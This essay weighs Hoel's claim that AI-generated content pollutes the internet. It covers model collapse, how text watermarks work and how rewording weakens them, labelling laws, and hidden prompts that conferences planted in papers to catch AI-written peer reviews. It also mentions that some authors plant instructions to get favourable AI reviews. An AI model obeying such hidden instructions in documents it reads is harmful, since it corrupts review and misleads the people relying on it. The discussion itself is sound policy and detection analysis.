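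The low figure does not show that AI music would stay marginal if companies left it alone. Deezer has kept the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations since 2025, and withholds royalties from streams it finds fraudulent. In a blind test that Deezer commissioned, 97% of people could not tell fully AI-generated music from human music, so listeners would probably not have filtered it out by ear.

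### What AI pollution uses up

When one of Hardin's cattle eats grass, the others can't eat it. Information is different, because a million people can copy a poem without using it up, and a bad poem on another website does not alter a good one. On the radio, Hoel defined culture as everything people read, watch and see online. It is hard to say how culture in that broad sense could run out.

A better candidate for the shared resource is the attention of the people who have to sort good work from bad. *What's AI Slop?* (Solove, 2026) reproduces a magazine account of how AI-written stories affected Clarkesworld, a science-fiction magazine that takes submissions from anyone. In late 2022 its editor, Neil Clarke, began to receive large numbers of stories written by ChatGPT, many with the same plot about three scientists who save the Earth. They were fairly easy to recognise, but someone still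 had to open each one. On 20 February 2023, with AI submissions on course to equal the legitimate ones, Clarke temporarily closed the magazine to new work. The senders had used up attention that honest writers also needed, which is very similar to herders overgrazing Hardin's pasture.

The legal scholars Jessica Silbey and Woodrow Hartzog include this imbalance in their definition of slop, which Solove also quotes. They define slop as AI output that takes little effort to produce, puts a disproportionate burden on the people who receive it, and tends to degrade the field it enters. They say it floods the field and hides better work, devalues human effort, and introduces errors. Their definition improves on Hoel's because it makes slop a matter of degree and ties it to a sometimes measurable burden, such as the hours an editor spends dealing with it.

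Search is a shared resource in a similar sense. A results page has room for only a few answers, so a fluent falsehood near the top pushes a true answer down. Trust is harder to measure, but fakes can deplete it in a similar way. A reader who has met several fakes starts to doubt honest pages too, which hurts honest publishers. Jin Jo Garten, a Chickasaw listener from Oklahoma, told WBUR that she no longer trusted any of Facebook's Native American culture groups, because whenever she looked up the creators they were from other countries. She didn't say that AI was involved, so people can evidently deplete trust without it, though doing so takes less effort with AI.

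### Companies, communities and the state

Hoel's claim that companies won't restrain themselves is too general. Deezer sells access to music, so it has a reason to keep junk out, and it plans to let users exclude AI tracks from their search results before the end of 2026. A company that sells AI tools earns money from heavy use, so it has less reason to care where the output ends up. Some distributors also profit from volume. Amazon responded to a flood of AI books by limiting authors to three new titles a day, a limit few human writers would reach.

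Where companies fail, the people who share a resource may be able to manage it without the state. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that communities often do this. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined people who broke it and kept half of each fine. The arrangements that lasted tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, rules users had helped to make, and penalties that started small. Hardin later conceded that he should have specified an "unmanaged" commons.

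Parts of the internet resemble Törbel in having someone who can monitor who takes part and exclude people. Clarkesworld reopened within weeks, Hoel bans people who post AI text in his comment section, and the organisers of ICML rejected papers by reviewers who broke its rules on AI. The open web has no such boundary, and a spammer who loses one site can start another the same afternoon. Since most of the growth in AI text has come from little-connected sites, Ostrom's work is a good reason to doubt that every online commons needs a law, but not to doubt that some do.

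### Does AI spoil its own training data?

Hoel thinks the pollution harms AI companies too. In the op-ed that The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted, he says they are "in the same boat" as the public because of model collapse, in which models degrade when trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. On the radio, he accused the companies of hypocrisy for keeping AI text out of their training data while expecting people to consume it.

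Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described the effect in 2023 and published a fuller study in Nature in 2024. A model learns from a finite sample of text, so it tends to miss rare things. If an unusual word does not appear in one model's output, a successor trained only on that output cannot learn it, and the loss is permanent. Small errors also build up over generations. The team trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

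The result depends heavily on throwing the human text away. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data in each round, the models got only slightly worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) went further and kept everything, adding each generation's output to all the data that came before. In a simple statistical model, they showed that the error after n generations is n times the original if new data replaces old. If the data accumulates, the error is only

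1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the original, which never exceeds about 1.64. Each new batch makes up a smaller fraction of the total, so its errors count for less. They also found that accumulation prevented collapse in language models and image generators.

The web is closer to the case where data accumulates, since archives still hold the pages that people wrote before 2022. Developers can also choose what to train on. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models that paired model designs with public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, while better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The newer collections came from broader scrapes and better filtering, and these improvements evidently outweighed any damage from AI text.

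Larger models have kept improving too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the evaluation group METR, analysed 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any later training. The models' loss fell about seven times faster after February 2026 than in the years before, while AI text was spreading across the web faster than ever. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time.

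The OpenAI measurements come from the company's own code, so they don't show whether web text has become worse as training material. Other improvements could be hiding some harm. But AI pollution has not halted AI progress. Companies can filter their data and keep old copies, while someone searching for facts about snakes has to use the web as it is. The pollution therefore affects the companies less, and they have less reason to clean it up than Hoel supposes.

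### The printing press and older junk

Meghna Chakrabarti, who hosted the WBUR programme, asked Hoel how his fears differed from early fears about the printing press, which the people who controlled written information expected to cause a flood of rubbish and social decay. Hoel replied that nobody fully understands how AI systems work or knows how capable they will become. He said that if they could produce perfect content at a click, there might be no human writers or artists left.

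This is a weak defence of the pollution argument. A worthless web page wastes the same amount of time whether or not anyone understands the software behind it, and perfect content would not be pollution. Hoel gave a better answer later in the programme, when he pointed out that ChatGPT could write a thousand student essays for a few dollars. The press made copying cheap, but a person still had to write each pamphlet, whereas AI has made the writing cheap too.

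Another objection is that people were filling the internet with junk for profit long before ChatGPT. In *The AI apocalypse is already here*, on Freethought Blogs, the biologist PZ Myers blames money first, recommendation algorithms second, and AI only third. Myers does not mention Hoel, who also says that the trouble starts with an internet economy that runs on clicks. But Myers's account does count against Hoel's remedy, because a law aimed at AI would leave the incentive to publish junk in place.

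In early 2024, a commenter on the post doubted that AI content would stay so cheap. The commenter argued that AI start-ups were subsidising the spammers and that some of the spam would disappear once prices rose. So far, the growth figures suggest that AI content is still increasing.

Deni Ellis Béchard is more hopeful. In Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle*, he argues that new media have always produced rubbish and then art. Samuel Johnson earned his early living on Grub Street, the London district of hack writers in the 1700s, and Francis Ford Coppola and Martin Scorsese learned their craft on cheap B-movies. Béchard accepts that AI is different in one way, since slop costs almost nothing to make but takes up audiences' attention and leaves them in doubt.

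His examples raise a further difficulty, because hack work helped art partly by paying beginners to practise. A writer may learn from producing bad pamphlets, but probably learns very little about film by having software make thousands of videos that he never watches. People who work closely with AI tools may well develop a craft, as some of the artists Béchard has in mind seem to have done, but those who run the unattended channels that worry Hoel most are the least likely to.

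### When the imitations are good

The pollution argument fails if AI content becomes good enough to be worth people's time, but Hoel's older worry about a "semantic apocalypse", in which art loses its meaning, would still apply. In *Welcome to the semantic apocalypse*, a post on The Intrinsic Perspective about the Ghibli-style images of March 2025, he compares a scene that took a studio artist 15 months with an imitation that he prompted in 30 seconds and admits is worse. Hoel's son picks the Ghibli film *My Neighbor Totoro* to watch with his sister every weekend, and Hoel expected to feel more distant from the film the next time he joined them.

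Semantic satiation, the mechanism Hoel proposes, may happen because neurons respond less strongly to repetition. But a word recovers its meaning soon after the repetition stops. If this is also true of art, *Totoro* should recover once people tire of the filter, and Hoel would need another mechanism to explain a lasting loss.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in "The Colors Of Her Coat". Medieval painters made ultramarine, a prized blue, from a stone mined in Afghanistan, and it was so expensive that they kept it mainly for the Virgin Mary's coat. Chemists later learned to make it cheaply, and now people hardly notice it. Similarly, hearing the tenor Enrico Caruso was the event of a lifetime until the phonograph let anyone hear him at home. Alexander asks whether these were semantic apocalypses too.

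He doesn't use the history to dismiss Hoel. He says some of the earlier losses were real, and he isn't fully convinced that greater variety or new art forms make up for them. Yet he can't wish that nobody had invented the phonograph. He thinks people can recover much of the wonder by paying attention, as G. K. Chesterton claimed to do with his thousandth sunset. Since not everyone will manage this, he supports Hoel's search for a society-wide solution, but he thinks people are responsible for their own relationship to art in the meantime.

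Alexander's example of photography, which took over the painter's job of recording what Paris looked like, is closer to the Ghibli filter than the example of Caruso is. Records gave more people access to Caruso, while a Ghibli filter gives them something that Hayao Miyazaki, the studio's co-founder, did not make and would probably dislike. Hoel's comparison with polluted rivers is of little use here, because the pictures are not harmful in themselves. Even a perfectly reliable label would not help much, since a viewer who knows that a picture is an imitation has still seen one more picture in the Ghibli style.

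## Watermarking and the proposed Clean Internet Act

A reliable watermark could do more against low-effort content, and Hoel's proposed law depends on one. In the op-ed that The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted, he calls for a Clean Internet Act that would force AI companies to build "patterns not easily removable" into their models' output. He gives almost no other detail about the law.

Unlike the US Clean Air Act, which limits emissions, Hoel's act would not restrict what anyone generates or publishes. Amazon could still sell AI-written workbooks, and YouTube could still recommend AI cartoons to toddlers, but watermarks would give both companies a better way to identify them. Whether pollution fell would depend on what platforms, editors and readers did with that information.

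### Marks, labels and detectors

People use the word "watermark" loosely. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 bills, laws and other policy documents from the United States and the EU. Some used the word only for hidden patterns, while others used it for any method of tracing content.

Hoel's proposed watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself. Provenance metadata is a record of origin attached to a file, and it is easily lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) mentions that uploads, format changes and screenshots can remove it. A visible label, such as the one YouTube puts under some videos, is for viewers. Detectors such as Pangram judge finished text by its style, so they need no help from the company that made the model. Text copied from a chat window has no file to carry metadata, so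 a lasting mark has to be in the choice of words.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software then picks one at random in line with those probabilities. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a way to hide a pattern in these choices:

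1. The software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a favoured part, here half of it, and the rest.
3. The software slightly raises the scores of the favoured tokens before it picks one.
4. It repeats this for the next token, with a new division.
5. Later, a detector that has the key reconstructs each division and counts the favoured tokens in the text.

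Someone writing without the key will land on favoured tokens about half the time. In a text of T tokens, the detector therefore expects T/2 of them by chance, with a standard deviation of √T/2. If it finds G favoured tokens, it calculates

z = (G − T/2) / (√T/2),

which is the number of standard deviations above chance.

A detector could work on a workbook or a full peer review, but most of the replies on X that Hoel complains about are too short. If 70% of the tokens in a 200-token text are favoured, z is about 5.7, a score that roughly one human text in 100 million would reach by chance. In a 20-token post with the same proportion, z is only 1.8, which about one human post in 17 would reach. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text only when z is above 4, which gives about three false alarms per 100,000 human texts. With 70% of tokens favoured, a text needs more than 100 tokens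 to pass that threshold.

The method also needs the model to have a real choice of words. After "Barack", the next word is nearly always "Obama", whichever half of the vocabulary it falls in. In a test on 200-token passages, the detector caught 98.4% of the watermarked ones. Most of those it missed were predictable text, such as passages the model had memorised.

### SynthID in 2026

The most important deployed system is Google DeepMind's SynthID, which has versions for text, images, audio and video. The text version differs slightly from the method above in that it holds a kind of tournament among the likely next words, and the key and the preceding words determine the winner. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look just as random to the players, but someone who knows which digit the game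 started from can check them afterwards.

Google tested the system on part of the live traffic of Gemini, its chatbot, and found no significant difference in how users rated marked and unmarked answers. This supports Hoel's statement that there was no evidence that watermarks made models worse. The finding may not apply to every watermarking method, since *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) cites studies in which watermarking reduced models' performance.

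Fábrega and colleagues knew of only three companies that had deployed hidden watermarks by September 2025: Google, Meta and Amazon. OpenAI adopted SynthID for images in May 2026 and for audio in July. Anthropic uses a version of the text system in Claude models released since 2 August 2026, for users worldwide. By 8 November, it also listed at least two older models as marked.

Outsiders can't easily check such statements. Desyatirikov tried to confirm Claude's watermark without the key, using only prompts and responses, and found a pattern in a marked Claude model and none in two models that Anthropic then listed as unmarked. But the marked model refused many requests, and some kinds more than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance. Regulators enforcing a Clean Internet Act would probably need the companies' keys, or at least access to their detectors.

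### Objections from Hoel's readers

Hoel announced the op-ed on The Intrinsic Perspective, and several readers objected to the remedy in the comments. One disputed that the companies were refusing to pursue watermarking, since OpenAI had hired the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to work on it. The same reader thought a strong watermark was impossible and challenged Hoel to devise one the reader could not break. Others wrote that rewording defeats the marks, that the marks work badly on short texts, and that people can avoid them by using open models, which anyone can download and run. Readers also worried that false positives would get innocent people accused.

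Hoel replied that Aaronson himself had described a working prototype, so the obstacle was a lack of will to use it. He accepted that skilled people could defeat a watermark but thought few would bother, especially if the law banned tools for removing marks. He imagined an ambitious student who would have to trust a dubious website with their grade. He argued that rewording the text with another company's model wouldn't help either, because that model would add its own mark.

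The last reply works only if nearly all popular models carry watermarks and whoever checks a text can test for each mark. Anthropic's key can't be used to check whether another company's model wrote a text. Open models are a bigger gap, because whoever runs one controls the step that adds the watermark. Hoel doubted that open models would be as advanced or as widely used as the companies' own.

Editing also weakens the watermark. Each changed word alters the division for at least the next word too, so changing a quarter of the words destroys more than a quarter of the evidence. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's own figures for the text watermark the company introduced in October 2026. Its detector caught about 80% of unedited 200-token passages, but only 17% once a quarter of the words had changed. This watermark is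 not the "not easily removable" pattern Hoel describes, though the detector would still catch many people who paste in a reply without editing it.

OpenAI set the detector to wrongly flag about 1% of human passages. A school that checked one passage from each of 1,000 honest students would accuse about ten of them. A stricter setting would wrongly flag fewer students but miss more AI text. One reader's complaint about a "huge false positive rate" was about detectors that analyze style and doesn't apply to a watermark with a strict threshold.

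A correct detection can still be unfair. According to Anthropic, a translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chose every word, even if a person wrote the original. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that proofreading can also trigger the mark, although Anthropic says light corrections usually leave too few marked words to register. Detecting the mark doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A researcher who has a model polish a paper they wrote in a second language could therefore get the same result as someone who never did the research.

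### Why OpenAI held its watermark back

Hoel told his readers that companies don't want detectable products, and the op-ed attributes their reluctance to the industry's "bottom line". Four months later, reporting on OpenAI partly confirmed this. The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, which summarises an August 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation, says that OpenAI had a text watermark and a detector ready for about a year. The company was divided over releasing them, partly because this could cost it money. In a survey, some ChatGPT users had said they would use it less if it had watermarks. Fábrega and colleagues put the figure at 30% and write that these users said they would stop using it altogether.

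OpenAI had pursued watermarking, as the reader said, and had a working system it wasn't using, as Hoel said. But OpenAI also gave reasons unrelated to revenue. It worried that even a low rate of false positives would be harmful, that people would stigmatise non-native speakers who used ChatGPT legitimately, and that users could easily remove the mark. Its later test results suggest that the last worry was sincere.

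In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) listed OpenAI's text watermark as unreleased research. OpenAI adopted text watermarking on 5 October 2026. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), the company presents it as a response to the EU's AI Act and says that the technology has "significant limitations". Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (2026) reports that the system, textGrain, covers eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, and that business customers who build on OpenAI's models can opt in anywhere.

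OpenAI's conduct is good evidence for Hoel's remedy, whatever the company's motives were. It had a working watermark for years without releasing it, then introduced one where the law required it. Anthropic also says it added its watermark to comply with the EU's rules. A company that marks its text voluntarily risks losing users to a rival that doesn't, and a rule that applies to every company removes much of that risk.

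### Hidden instructions in peer review

Hoel praises teachers who hide requests in their essay prompts. This method marks the assignment instead of the AI's output, so it does not need an AI company's cooperation. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, adapted the idea to papers under review, and two major conferences used it in 2026.

ICML's organisers had tested their hidden instructions on leading models beforehand, and most of the models followed them more than 80% of the time. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report that the instructions caught 506 people, all of whom had agreed not to use a language model. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged even one review.

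Agarwal and colleagues write that the trap was easy to get around and was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Hundreds of researchers fell for it anyway, with their own papers at stake, which is some of the best evidence for Hoel's view that ordinary users don't bother with evasion. But in the later survey, a much larger share of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model than the trap caught, so it probably missed most of the people who broke the rule.

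NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in its 2026 papers, and some of its reviewers were unhappy. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer says that such a trap presumes bad faith and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. It also confused honest reviewers. Auer found the hidden text after converting a PDF to a Word document and at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted the instructions. His suspicion was reasonable, since some authors have done this to get favourable reviews from AI. Nihar Shah, who ran the ICML effort, said researchers there had shown "overwhelming support" for it. The NeurIPS organisers declined to discuss the details, and The Transmitter does not report how many reviews were caught.

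### What existing laws and bills require

The essential features of Hoel's proposal are that it would apply to text and that the mark would have to be hard to remove. Since he wrote, the EU, California and China have all made rules about marking AI content or put earlier ones into effect, and members of both houses of the US Congress introduced bills in 2026. The full text of the Senate bill, the *AI Labeling Act of 2026*, is available, and S&P Global (2026) describes the House bill.

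| Measure | Status | Must companies mark text? | Must the mark resist removal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies from 2 August 2026 | Yes | Must be "robust" as far as technically feasible |
| California AI Transparency Act | Became law in 2024 | No, only images, video and audio | Yes, as far as technically feasible |
| China's labelling measures | Apply from 1 September 2025 | Yes | No set standard, but nobody may maliciously remove a label |
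| Senate: AI Labeling Act | Bill, 2026 | No, only recommendations | A working group would consider it |
| House: Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act | Bill, April 2026 | No, only guidelines | Platforms may not strip marks; technical standards to follow |

The EU's rule is the closest to Hoel's proposal. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, says the European Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026 require the origin of a generated block of text to be marked, detectable and verifiable, as with an image or a synthetic voice. Models launched before August have a transition period. The duty does not cover AI that only helps with standard editing, which should protect some people who use a model to fix their grammar.

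California's law has the stronger wording on removal. Hidden marks must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where that is technically feasible. Companies must also offer a public detection tool, and each violation carries a $5,000 penalty. The law's definition of generative AI includes systems that write text, but its marking requirements don't cover text. China requires both visible and hidden labels, but the hidden ones go mainly in the file's metadata, which is lost when someone copies and pastes a paragraph.

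The Senate bill would require both a visible label and a machine-readable one, and would ban tools made for removing them. It would apply only to content that a reasonable person would believe was made without generative AI. The strangest videos for toddlers might therefore be exempt, because an adult can see that software made them. YouTube's disclosure rules have a similar gap for animation. The House bill would not bind anyone until at least two and a half years after enactment.

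The COPIED Act, a Senate bill that did not pass, was closer to Hoel's wording. It would have required companies to take reasonable measures so that information about a work's origin was "not easily removed, altered, or separated" from it.

The 43 bills and laws in the study by Fábrega and colleagues predate most of this activity, and only seven of them passed. Fourteen would have made AI companies mark their output, as Hoel wants, while 26 put a duty on users. Seventeen covered anything AI had been used on, however slightly. Read literally, that could include a spell-checked letter or an ordinary phone photograph, and people would learn very little from a label that appears on nearly everything.

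Fábrega and colleagues also find that lawmakers often don't make clear which technology they mean or what it has to withstand. They conclude that no existing or future method of tracing content will be enough on its own. They still agree with Hoel that legislation may be necessary, because companies have little commercial reason to make AI content easy to identify. They suggest that governments could arrange independent tests of whether the marks work.

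### Compulsory labels and free speech

In the United States, opponents can also challenge labelling laws under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to silence it. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, has objected to compulsory AI labels on this ground. A satirist required to put a disclaimer across a fake campaign video, for instance, must deliver the government's message along with the joke. Fábrega and colleagues report that Louisiana's governor vetoed an AI disclosure bill in 2024, citing First Amendment concerns and the need for more study.

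The objection is weaker against Hoel's proposal than against most of these bills. The Louisiana bill would have made users add a disclosure, whereas his act would place the duty on AI companies, and a hidden pattern doesn't interrupt a joke or change its meaning. The watermark could still discourage people from writing anonymously with AI if they feared that someone could trace the text to them. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, and the Senate bill does not require companies to put personal information in their marks. A Clean Internet Act would need to keep information that identifies users out of watermarks, but the op-ed doesn't mention this.
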